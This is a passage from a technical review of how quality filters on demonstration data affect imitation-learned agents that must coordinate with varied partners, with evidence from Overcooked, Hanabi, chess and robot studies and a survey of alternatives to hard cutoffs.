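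To limit its size, Tang and colleagues assume that the expert's recordings cover every state. The coverage constant $\beta$ is the smallest share of the expert's time that any state receives. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average imitation error in the states the expert visits, and let $u$ limit how much a single joint action can change the expected result if the agents return to the expert's advice afterwards. For behavior cloning, the regret gap is then at most of order

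$$\frac{\varepsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}.$$

The bound divides by $\beta$ because a deviating agent may lead the group to spend most of its time in a state the expert rarely visits. The error in such a state can be as large as $\varepsilon/\beta$ even when the average error is small. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the regret gap reaches this order, so no better general bound exists under the same assumptions.

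If a cutoff reduces the rarest state's share of the data from 1% to 0.1%, the bound becomes ten times looser, and if it removes the state entirely, no bound remains. The bound is weak in most realistic games even before filtering, because with a thousand possible states $\beta$ cannot exceed 0.001. Performance need not fall by the same factor as the bound loosens, since a policy that generalizes well from similar states could do much better than the bound guarantees.

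Tang and colleagues also show that the two gaps are equal when there is only one agent, so tests of filtering on a single robot can't reveal this problem.

### Removing weak training partners

The closest controlled test of losing weak partners comes from reinforcement learning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method for preparing an Overcooked agent to work with strangers:

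1. Train 32 agents separately, each by playing with copies of itself. Save each agent before training, at the point where it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent by reinforcement learning, with partners drawn at random from them.

The separately trained agents may settle on different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. To test how much the weaker versions matter, Strouse and colleagues repeated step 2 with only the 32 fully trained partners. In another experiment, these 32 also differed in the size and type of their neural networks. The table shows soup deliveries per game, averaged over five kitchens.

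| Test partner | All 96 training partners | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without half-trained and untrained partners in its training, the agent made less than half as many deliveries with the human proxy and almost none with untrained agents, which act more or less at random. Varying the networks recovered only part of the loss.

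A third of the varied test agents had no training, and another third had stopped training halfway. If the untrained ones scored like those in the last row, the other two-thirds averaged about 12.5 deliveries with the full agent and 9.9 with the reduced one. The loss was therefore probably largest with the weakest partners but also occurred with better ones.

Removing the weaker versions also shrank the pool from 96 policies to 32, but the smaller pool doesn't explain the drop. An agent trained with a pool of 12 policies (four separately trained agents, each saved at three points) still made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy.

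The difference also appeared in an online study in which 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the full agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the agent trained only with skilled partners, and participants also preferred the full agent. Its advantage over agents from other training methods seems to come partly from flexibility. In kitchens with two cooking pots, people and the full agent used both about equally, while the agents from other methods used one much more than the other. Some participants complained of partners that got stuck until the participant moved out of the way.

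Strouse and colleagues filtered training partners rather than imitation data, which limits what their result implies for cloning. Their agent learned by trial and error, so it could discover a good response to a clumsy partner, whereas a cloned policy can copy only the responses that demonstrators showed. Keeping weak partners in the data may therefore help a cloned policy less, particularly if the demonstrators handled those partners badly. The experiment also removed all the weaker partners, as a very strict cutoff would, and these included untrained agents, which are worse partners than almost any person. A mild cutoff on human recordings might do far less damage.

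Training with weak partners can also hurt an agent's performance. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an Overcooked agent called TALENTS that outperformed its competitors in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, neither player can finish a soup alone. When all methods learned from the same varied population, TALENTS scored 57 there with new partners, while a simpler agent scored 79. The paper's proposed explanation is that TALENTS practiced with many ineffective partners, so it earned few rewards to learn from.

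### Experts and beginners in Hanabi

Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, but in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees the other players' cards and not their own. Players must work out what to play from a limited supply of hints. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Experienced players rely on conventions about what hints mean, so a partner who doesn't know the conventions may misread the hints.

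Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, recruited 56 testers of different skill levels. Each tester played with two AI agents and with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and testers did not know which partner was which. Both agents started from a human model cloned from roughly 240,000 games on a public website. Hu and colleagues did not filter these games, which had an average score of 15.88.

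One agent, BR-BC, learned by reinforcement learning to play well with the cloned model. The other, piKL3, trained with versions of the model at several skill levels. To create these versions, Hu and colleagues chose actions by

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the cloned model and $Q(a)$ is the score that a search program expects after action $a$. With a large $\lambda$, the choices stay close to ordinary human play. With a smaller one, they become stronger and less typical. The table shows the average scores, with standard errors.

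| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |

The human experts scored 23.1 with other experts and only 9.1 with beginners. Beginners make mistakes with any partner, so some of that drop is unavoidable, but BR-BC scored 14.8 with the same beginners. Across the 40 beginner and intermediate players, the human experts averaged 12.3 and BR-BC averaged 17.5, a difference of more than two standard errors.

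These results make a strict filter on team scores look risky. Games between experts would easily pass, but most games between experts and beginners would not. A policy cloned from the remaining games would have few examples of how experts fare with beginners. However, Hu and colleagues did not train such a policy. The two agents also did more than imitate, so their scores don't show what cloning from unfiltered data would achieve by itself.

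Using everyone's games probably also made BR-BC weaker with expert partners. With expert testers, it scored 6.2 points less than the human experts did. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share well-known conventions that were rare in the training data, because most experts play on other websites. Filtering for expert games might therefore have raised scores with expert partners but lowered them with beginners.

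The results for piKL3 suggest that this conflict may be partly avoidable. It scored slightly higher than BR-BC with experts and about the same with beginners, though the standard errors are too large to be sure. In a further test, experts played repeatedly with both agents, completing more than 110 games with each. They averaged 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with BR-BC, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.097$).

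### How researchers build test partners

Studies with human partners are expensive. Hu and colleagues could not collect enough games with people to test each part of their method separately. Most researchers therefore rely mainly on artificial partners, and how they build those partners determines which weaknesses a test can reveal.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer human proxies for Hanabi as a public service. Anyone can register an agent and have it play 1,000 games with the proxies, which remain on the organizers' server so that nobody can train on them. To build the two-player proxies, they first cloned a policy from about 100,000 games. They then improved it through self-play, with a loss that combines reinforcement learning and a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy:

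$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

The improvement stage made the proxies more reliable. The two cloned policies lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of self-play games, while the finished proxies did so in 0.1% or less. The proxies still predicted real players' moves correctly 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. They also gave hints at about the same rate as people.

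Even these consistent partners are hard to work with. On the two-player leaderboard, a policy cloned from the small public data set averaged 2.1 points. A version of BR-BC trained on the same data reached 19.4, and one trained on the full data reached 22.6, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data and avoids arbitrary conventions, reached 21.0. Fictitious Co-Play reached 14.0 in a single training run. Its varied set of simulated partners was therefore less useful here than in Overcooked, perhaps because none of them used human conventions.

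These proxies represent a narrow group of people, because all the games came from players who follow the H-group family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues note that players combine these conventions in different ways, so the data still include a range of styles. The average score was 23.1, compared with 15.9 in Hu and colleagues' data, and no game scored zero. An agent could therefore do very well with these proxies and still struggle with the beginners in Hu and colleagues' study.

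In Overcooked, a common approach is to train a separate group of agents for testing. The study of TALENTS used 12 agents with different preferences, created by rewarding them for different events in the kitchen. TALENTS itself learned from recordings of simulated agents, which it grouped into $K$ typical strategies. During a game, it keeps a weight $w_k$ for each strategy and updates it after every move:

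$$w_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_k\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The loss $\ell_k$ is large if strategy $k$ gave the partner's actual move a low probability, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change. The last term keeps every weight above zero, so a different strategy can gain the largest weight if the partner starts to play differently. The agent then plays the response it learned for the strategy with the largest weight.

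In a study that collected data from 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than two other agents. According to the study, TALENTS can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. If a cutoff removed all weak players from that data, the agent's list of strategies might include none like theirs, and it would treat a weak partner like the most similar strong one. So an agent that adapts during play may still depend on which data a filter kept.

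Ahmad and colleagues developed PASD, a method that trains an agent to learn a small set of skills and rewards it for using each skill consistently across partners. They tested it with separately trained self-play agents, a human proxy trained by behavioral cloning, and 19 people. The table shows PASD's average scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents | Cloned human proxy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
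| Cramped Room | 165.8 | 150.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 145.8 | 112.5 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 101.3 | 105.6 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 57.4 | 44.4 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 46.9 | 43.8 | 35.0 |

With people, PASD scored far more in Asymmetric Advantages than in Cramped Room, but with both kinds of artificial partner it scored more in Cramped Room. PASD beat HiPT, the other method that people tried, in every kitchen and with every kind of partner, so results with artificial partners did predict which of the two methods would do better with people. Artificial partners may be good enough to compare methods that differ a lot, but they are a poor guide to how well a method will do with people.

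The self-play agents came from early, middle and late stages of training, but Ahmad and colleagues averaged the results over these stages, so their table doesn't show whether PASD works equally well with weak and strong partners. The same authors developed a related method and evaluated it with the same three kinds of partner in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026).

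### When the proxy has the same gap

A proxy cloned from filtered data can hide the problem a test should find. In the narrow-passage example, the filter retained only the 60 cooks in 100 who keep left. The table shows how often two policies get through the passage with different partners.

| Policy | Proxy cloned from the kept cooks | Proxy cloned from all cooks | Partner who keeps right |
|---|---|---|---|
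| Cloned from all cooks | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| Cloned from the kept cooks | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The filtered policy looks perfect when paired with a proxy cloned from the cooks the filter kept. It also does better with a proxy cloned from everyone, since most cooks keep left. It fails completely with the other 40%, but this is visible only if the test reports results separately for each kind of partner.

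A proxy can lose the minority's behavior even when its training data isn't filtered. A proxy cloned from all 100 cooks keeps left every time if it always takes the most probable action. Hu and colleagues' cloned model used this rule and averaged 19.7 in self-play, compared with 15.9 for the people it learned from, so it may have made fewer mistakes than a typical partner would.

The choice of when to stop training can have a similar effect. Dizdarević and colleagues kept the version of each cloned policy with the highest self-play score, and Strouse and colleagues stopped training their human proxy when its self-play reward peaked. Both choices favor a proxy that plays well with copies of itself, which may be one that follows the most common convention.

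Sampling actions according to their probabilities would keep the minority's behavior, but a proxy cloned from all cooks would then go left in one encounter and right in the next, while each real cook is consistent. A policy that adapts to its partner could learn a real cook's habit after one encounter, but nothing useful about this proxy. Several proxies, each cloned from one player or a group of similar players, would be more realistic if there is enough data for each.

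Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each of five kitchens and used half of the data for their human proxy. Ahmad and colleagues note that proxies cloned from so little human data can favor one action and sometimes get stuck. Because of these flaws, an agent may score badly with such a proxy even if it can work with people.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train policies at several cutoffs with both types of filter, then pair each policy with partners of known skill. Simulated cooks would be the easiest place to start, since researchers can control who plays with whom. Coordination Ring suits this test because it has its own version of the narrow passage. Cooks can circle the kitchen in either direction, but they block each other if they choose opposite directions. Players' skill should vary independently of their preferred direction, and some of the better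 players should adapt to their partners. Without these adaptive players, the data would contain no good responses for either filter to preserve.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Split the players into a training group and a test group before any filtering, and record games within each group.
2. Filter the training group's data by player and, separately, by team score. Keep 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the data.
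3. Reduce every training set to the size of the smallest, counted in recorded actions. Counting games would be misleading, because demonstrator filtering may keep only one player's actions from a game.
4. Clone several policies from each set, with different random seeds.
5. Pair each policy with its own copy and with partners from the test group. Report the scores separately for weak, average and strong partners, and for each preferred direction.
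6. Measure how varied each policy's behavior is in the same situations, and count how many examples of play with weak partners its training data contain.

Filtered sets of equal size can still contain different numbers of players. With 100 training players, the strictest demonstrator filter leaves ten, while an equally strict group filter may leave a few games from each of many more. An additional comparison with ten randomly chosen players would show how much of any loss comes from having fewer demonstrators rather than from choosing the best ones.

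If the argument about lost partners is right, a stricter group filter should raise self-play scores while scores with weak partners stall or fall. Demonstrator filtering should hurt scores with weak partners less, provided the best players handled such partners well. With partners who prefer the less common direction, it may hurt scores as much as group filtering does, or more. If scores with every kind of partner rise along with self-play scores, the argument is wrong, at least for that game.

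The next step would be to use human recordings, which are harder to find. The public recordings of Overcooked are too few and too anonymous. The public Hanabi data from Dizdarević and colleagues contain no two-player game that scored below 13, so they include few examples of a team in serious trouble. A suitable data set would need to include weak players and identify each player across many games.

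Tests with people would also need to be larger than those so far. Individual scores in Hu and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, largely because some games end with a score of zero. A study would need about 160 games per policy at each skill level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two policies. Somewhat fewer might be enough if the same people played with both policies. Testing every cutoff this way would take thousands of games. It would be more practical to compare all the policies by pairing them with proxies cloned from unfiltered data, then test only plain cloning and the most informative cutoff with people.

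## Alternatives to a hard cutoff

Engineers have several options between keeping all the data and discarding everything that scores below a cutoff. Most retain more of the demonstrators' variety, but they need extra modeling or computation, or reduce average quality somewhat.

### Soft weights

The smallest change is to replace the indicator in the cutoff loss with a weight that rises smoothly with value:

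$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} w(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad w(v)=e^{v/T}.$$

When $T$ is large, all demonstrations count about equally, and lowering it shifts weight toward the best ones until they dominate. At $T=2.6$, a demonstration with a value of 6 counts a tenth as much as one with a value of 12.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 80% of demonstrations use style L, with an average value of 10, and 20% use style R, with an average of 8. It compares each cutoff with the soft weights that give the same average value. The last column shows the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, as a share of the data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted demonstrations that would be as informative as the weighted data.

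| Method | Average value | R's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-half cutoff | 11.3 | 8.3% | 50% |
| Soft weights, $T=2.6$ | 11.3 | 10.4% | 52% |
| Top-tenth cutoff | 13.3 | 3.0% | 10% |
| Soft weights, $T=1.17$ | 13.3 | 4.4% | 5% |

Soft weights preserve only a little more of R than a hard cutoff does. When selection is strong, they also halve the effective amount of data, because a few very high scores dominate the sum.

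The main advantage of weighting contributors instead of excluding the weaker ones is coverage of rare states. A flexible policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight in that state. If only two clumsy cooks ever dropped a plate, their actions have tiny weights, but the data contains no other actions for that state, so the policy can still learn from both cooks. A cutoff would remove these examples. In practice, the policy learns slowly from examples with tiny weights, so the advantage is probably smaller.

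Soft weights do not protect diversity over repeated rounds. Ten rounds at temperature $T$ have the same effect as one round at $T/10$, which is why the soft preference in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem still removes everything below the top reward.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen apply soft weights to multi-agent recordings in MisoDICE. A language model first compares pairs of recordings, and a second method turns these comparisons into a score for every recording. The $k$ recordings with the highest scores become the "expert" set. MisoDICE then clones all the data with the weight

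$$w = \exp\Big(\frac{A}{1+\alpha}-1\Big).$$

The advantage $A$ is high if the team's joint action, and the situations it leads to, are more typical of the expert set than of the data as a whole. A larger $\alpha$ makes the weights more even. All agents acting at the same moment get the same weight, so MisoDICE does not separate a good player from a poor teammate, which the Exchange Value tries to do.

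The tests used StarCraft battles, with 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings for each. Averaged over 19 battles, cloning all the data scored 6.9, cloning only the expert set scored 7.6, and MisoDICE scored 9.7. A policy trained with equal weight on the expert-set loss and the loss on all the data scored 8.0, and beat the expert-only policy in 16 of the 19 battles. This equal weighting is better evidence for soft weights than MisoDICE, which also learns which actions lead to good situations later. But in two of the other three battles, the expert-only policy scored much higher than the equally weighted one (12.6 to 9.7 and 4.3 to 1.5).

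These are self-play scores, so they don't show whether the extra data helped with unfamiliar partners. MisoDICE still needs a cutoff, $k$, to define its expert set. Results were best with $k$ around 200, the true number of expert recordings, and tended to be worse with 50 or 800.

### Labels instead of deletion

Another approach keeps every demonstration at full weight and tells the policy what kind of demonstration it is learning from. Each demonstration $\tau_i$ gets a label $z_i$, and the loss becomes

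$$L_z(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s, z_i).$$

When the policy is used, the engineer chooses the label. If the label is a quality score, the engineer can choose a high one. This has the same problem with luck as a cutoff. It can also fail in states from which no demonstrator did well, because the policy has never seen those states paired with a high score.

The label can instead describe style. Petitbois and colleagues give each demonstration its own list of ten numbers, which training adjusts along with the policy, so nobody has to name the styles. They measure how well the policy reproduces the demonstrators' mix of behaviors by adding up the absolute differences between each behavior's share in the demonstrations and its share in the policy's output. The total is 0 when the mixes are the same and 2 when they don't overlap.

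In one task, a robot arm had to pass six obstacles, and the data contained 24 equally common routes. The distance between plain cloning's distribution of routes and the data's was 1.917, the same as for a policy that always takes the same route. With style labels, the distance fell to 0.265, and the robot still finished 99.6% of its runs. In a maze with 12 routes of unequal popularity, the labels reduced the distance from 1.74 to 0.26.

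The labels made the policy fragile. When the maze runs began at slightly different points, the success rate fell from 100% to 45%, probably because the policy had learned each style only along one recorded path. Petitbois and colleagues therefore also trained each style on actions from similar demonstrations, with the weight

$$W(\tau_i,\tau_j) = e^{-\beta\,\nu(\tau_i,\tau_j)},$$

where $\nu$ is the distance between the two paths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This raised success from the shifted starts to 68%. But on the obstacle task, where starts were fixed, the distance from the demonstrators' mix rose from 0.27 to 0.48.

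Style labels also make a cutoff reversible. Petitbois and colleagues could request episodes of 70 to 80 steps without retraining, by sampling only the labels of demonstrations of that length. The same method could restrict a policy to the styles of high-value players, then switch to the styles of players who did well with weak partners when the policy is paired with a weak partner. Their experiments did not test selection by quality or by partner.

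### A separate cutoff for each style

A filter can also compare each demonstration only with others of the same style. The engineer groups the data by style and keeps a demonstration in group $g$ if its value exceeds that group's cutoff $c_g$. If every group keeps the same fraction of its demonstrations, all pass rates are equal, so by the pass-rate formula the styles keep their original shares.

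In the two-style example, keeping the top tenth of each style leaves R at 20% and gives an average value of 13.1. A single top-tenth cutoff gives 13.3 but reduces R to 3%. Preserving the rarer style lowers the average value by only 0.2 points here, though the drop would be larger if R were much worse than L.

Filtering within groups reliably preserves only the differences used to define the groups. A filter that groups cooks by the side they keep to in the narrow passage would preserve both conventions, but it could still remove every cook who handles spills well. Players in small groups are also hard to rank. If only two of 40 players share a style, the filter keeps one of them based on perhaps a few games. EV-Clustering already sorts players by behavior, so its clusters could serve as the groups. However, it gives all members of a cluster the same score, so choosing the best within a cluster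 would again require individual estimates.

These figures are calculated, not results from training. Of the methods Petitbois and colleagues mention, the closest is by Mao and colleagues (2024), who learn a small set of policies that behave differently and perform well. For language models, Tong and colleagues' data set treats each problem as a group and includes the same number of accepted answers for each. Hard problems take many more samples to reach that number.

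### Selecting for variety

A more direct approach is to choose a subset of the data for its variety. FAKTUAL, a pruning method by Sirigiri and colleagues, needs only the demonstrations. It treats each one as a path through camera features, robot positions and actions, and computes the path's signature, a series of integrals that captures its shape regardless of speed. It then computes the demonstrations' Vendi score from $K$, the matrix of similarities between their signatures. FAKTUAL adds demonstrations one at a time, choosing whichever raises this score most. For the last 10% to 50% of the subset, it can instead use the determinant of $K$, which favors unusual demonstrations.

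On a simulated door-opening task, training on 25 of 50 demonstrations chosen by FAKTUAL gave a success rate of 69%, compared with 60% for a random 25 and 67% for all 50. The advantage disappeared with larger subsets. At 35 demonstrations, the success rate was 67% with FAKTUAL and 68% with random selection. Results also varied greatly between training runs, from 60% to 74% for the selected 25. On three of four tasks with a real robot, training on the selected subset worked better than training on the full data set.

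One of the real tasks suggests that removing demonstrations can help by balancing the data. The robot had to put a marker in a pen holder, and in most recordings the marker was on the robot's left. The recordings FAKTUAL selected were spread more evenly across the different positions.

The measure can only preserve differences that its description of the data captures. FAKTUAL did not distinguish between the five lighting conditions in a drawer-opening task. Sirigiri and colleagues also advise against wrist-mounted cameras, whose images make all demonstrations look different.

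Demonstrations selected for variety still need to be judged for quality. In simulated tests, FAKTUAL generally beat random selection but did worse than most methods that use the policy's own results. The study used only successful demonstrations. Sirigiri and colleagues warn that a method that selects for variety would favor a harmful demonstration that looks very different from the rest, as some may.

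### Generating varied successes

Developers with a good simulator can create variety among successes instead of searching for it in existing recordings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, did this in four steps:

1. Start with 20 human demonstrations of a task. A program, the generator, learns by reinforcement learning to solve the task from states near the end of a demonstration, then from earlier and earlier ones.
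2. Give the generator a random list of three numbers, $z$, in each episode, and reward it for moving in a different way for each $z$.
3. Discard failed episodes, and successful ones with dangerous contacts.
4. Train a robot policy on 3,000 of the remaining episodes.

Leaving out the safety penalty, the reward at each step is

$$\tilde r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y(\tau)\,\big\langle \phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t),\, z\big\rangle.$$

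Here $\phi$ is a learned description of the state, so the last factor is large when the state changes in the direction that $z$ specifies. The term $y(\tau)$ is one if the episode succeeds and zero otherwise, so the generator gets no reward for failing in new ways. Without this condition, the generator did not learn the task at all.

The resulting policies succeeded in 62% of simulated runs and 78% of real-robot runs, averaged over four tasks. Policies trained on 3,000 episodes from the same generator without the diversity reward succeeded in 40% and 39%, respectively. Both data sets were the same size and contained only successes, so the gap is strong evidence that variety among successes can matter.

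As $\alpha$ rose, the episodes became more varied, but the policy's success peaked at an intermediate value, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments with simpler policies. Luo and colleagues found that the pretrained model $\pi_{0.5}$ did best with uniform paths, but the same model benefited from variety in Park and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues created variety by forcing detours, while Park and colleagues' generator could find its own routes. Another possibility is that the generator produced an unusually narrow data set without the diversity reward.

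Park and colleagues used the Vendi score to measure diversity among episodes from one fixed starting scene and coverage across the full data set. Across seven ways of generating data, coverage predicted success somewhat better than diversity did, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.39, but seven points are too few to be confident about that difference.

The method requires an accurate simulator that can start from any state, and a clear test of success. It also discards many successful episodes. Only about half passed the safety filter on the two tasks for which Park and colleagues report this. The method does not remove the need for recovery data, because success rose further when they added examples of how to correct the policy's errors.

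### Alternating between rewards

In the repeated loops described earlier, a single fixed reward eventually removes every output below the maximum. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that switching between conflicting rewards can prevent this. In each selection, the curator uses reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and reward $r_2$ otherwise, and applies the chosen reward to the whole batch of candidates. With very large batches, one round multiplies the probability of output $x$ by the factor

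$$\frac{q\,e^{r_1(x)}}{Z_1}+\frac{(1-q)\,e^{r_2(x)}}{Z_2},$$

where $Z_i$ is the average of $e^{r_i(x)}$ over the current model's outputs.

The denominators protect rare outputs. If outputs that $r_1$ favors become rare, $Z_1$ falls and those outputs get a larger boost. Suppose $r_1$ gives output A a reward of 3 and output B a reward of 0, and $r_2$ does the reverse. If A starts with 90% of the probability and $q$ is one half, its share falls to 65% after one round and 53% after two, approaching 50% over further rounds. With $r_1$ alone, it would rise to 99.4% after one round.

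Variety survives in Falahati and colleagues' model because a single preference governs each batch. Zhao and colleagues' result that disagreement among curators does not preserve variety seems to contradict this, but in their model the disagreement varies from output to output, so it averages out over a large batch.

Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The outputs that are nearly optimal under $r_1$ (region 1) do not overlap with those that are nearly optimal under $r_2$ (region 2), and the initial model can produce both.
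- Outputs outside both regions lose probability in every round by at least a fixed factor.
- Each reward clearly prefers its own region. Let $\kappa_1$ be an upper limit on $e^{r_1}$ in region 2 relative to region 1, and let $\kappa_2$ be the reverse limit for $r_2$. Then $q$ must lie between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$.

Under these conditions, region 1's share of the outputs eventually stays between

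$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

If both limits are 0.1 and the curator uses $r_1$ 30% of the time, region 1 gets 22% to 33% of the outputs. If the curator uses $r_1$ 5% of the time, the theorem doesn't guarantee region 1 any outputs.

Falahati and colleagues repeated Ferbach and colleagues' experiment on small images from ten classes, with each reward favoring one class. The model's final effective number of classes, converted from entropy, was 1.0 with one reward, 3.0 with two and 5.4 with five. This number also depended heavily on how evenly the rewards were used. It was 2.2 when two rewards were used 40% and 60% of the time, and about 1.0 when they were used 30% and 70% of the time. In a simpler simulation with two clusters of points, the model collapsed to a compromise between two rewards when the points that scored highest under each were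 close together.

The theorem protects variety between the regions but not necessarily within them. If $r_1$ is slightly higher for one output in region 1, that output may still displace the others there. Average reward is also lower, because outputs from region 2 score poorly under $r_1$. A harmful reward would preserve harmful outputs in the same way.

The idea could extend to choosing demonstrators. In the four-player example, a filter on Exchange Value drops player C, the only one who does well with D. A filter that alternates between scores with B and scores with D would pick A and then C, keeping someone suited to each kind of partner. However, this requires knowing in advance which kinds of partner matter.

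### Training on everyone and sharpening at use

A policy can also learn from everyone and remove errors only when it acts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this in chess. If $k$ players each contribute equally to the data in every position $x$, a model that imitates them perfectly plays move $y$ with their average probability:

$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

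Sampling from this average cannot beat the best player, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. Lowering the sampling temperature changes this by making likely moves likelier. At temperature $\tau$, a sampler typically raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote.

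Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% spread their errors evenly over six bad moves. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, and practically always near zero. But if the 60% all make the same tempting mistake, the model practically always plays that mistake at temperatures near zero. Lowering the temperature therefore depends on diverse errors to work, and a filter that leaves only players with similar habits could make it less effective.

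Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from a public chess website, limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data, which had less varied moves in common positions than the other two data sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

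Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%.

These experiments removed strong players instead of weak ones, so they don't compare sharpening with a quality filter. They show that a model trained on weak players' data can play much better than any of those players did.

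Sharpening requires no extra training, but it removes variety when the model is used, just as a filter removes it from the data. In the narrow passage, it would turn a model of all 100 cooks into one that always keeps left. Unlike filtering, sharpening leaves the other behavior in the model, and an engineer can restore it by raising the temperature.

### When a plain cutoff is still the better choice

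Sabotage is the clearest case where alternatives to a hard cutoff can fail. If a quarter of the players are saboteurs and soft weights count each of them a tenth as much as a competent player, saboteurs still supply 3% of the weighted data. In states that only saboteurs reach, the policy copies them completely, so the better coverage of soft weights becomes a weakness. A separate cutoff for each style would treat sabotage as a style and keep it at 25% of the data, and a method that selects for variety might even favor it. Sharpening could suppress sabotage in ordinary situations, where competent players are the majority, but saboteurs may be the majority in the situations they create.

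The same applies to behavior that is unacceptable even when the task succeeds. Park and colleagues compared a penalty for unwanted contact during the generator's training with a hard filter on the finished episodes. On one peg-insertion task, the penalty alone reduced unwanted contact from 73.0 to 22.9 newton-seconds per episode, the filter alone reduced it to 3.3, and the two together reduced it to 1.2. The penalty also nearly doubled the share of successful episodes that passed the filter, from 24% to 46%. Engineers can also set a fixed minimum for safety or basic competence and apply one of the gentler methods to the data that meets it.

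A plain cutoff can also be better when training data are scarce. Preserving five styles in a set of 20 demonstrations leaves four examples of each, which may be too few for a difficult task. Groups, style labels and learned weights are also less reliable when they come from a few recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues' clean demonstrations helped most in their smallest training sets, but they came from a much larger pool. If the whole pool is small, even a cutoff may remove demonstrations the policy needs, as happened when Agia and colleagues' robot had to place a nut on a peg.
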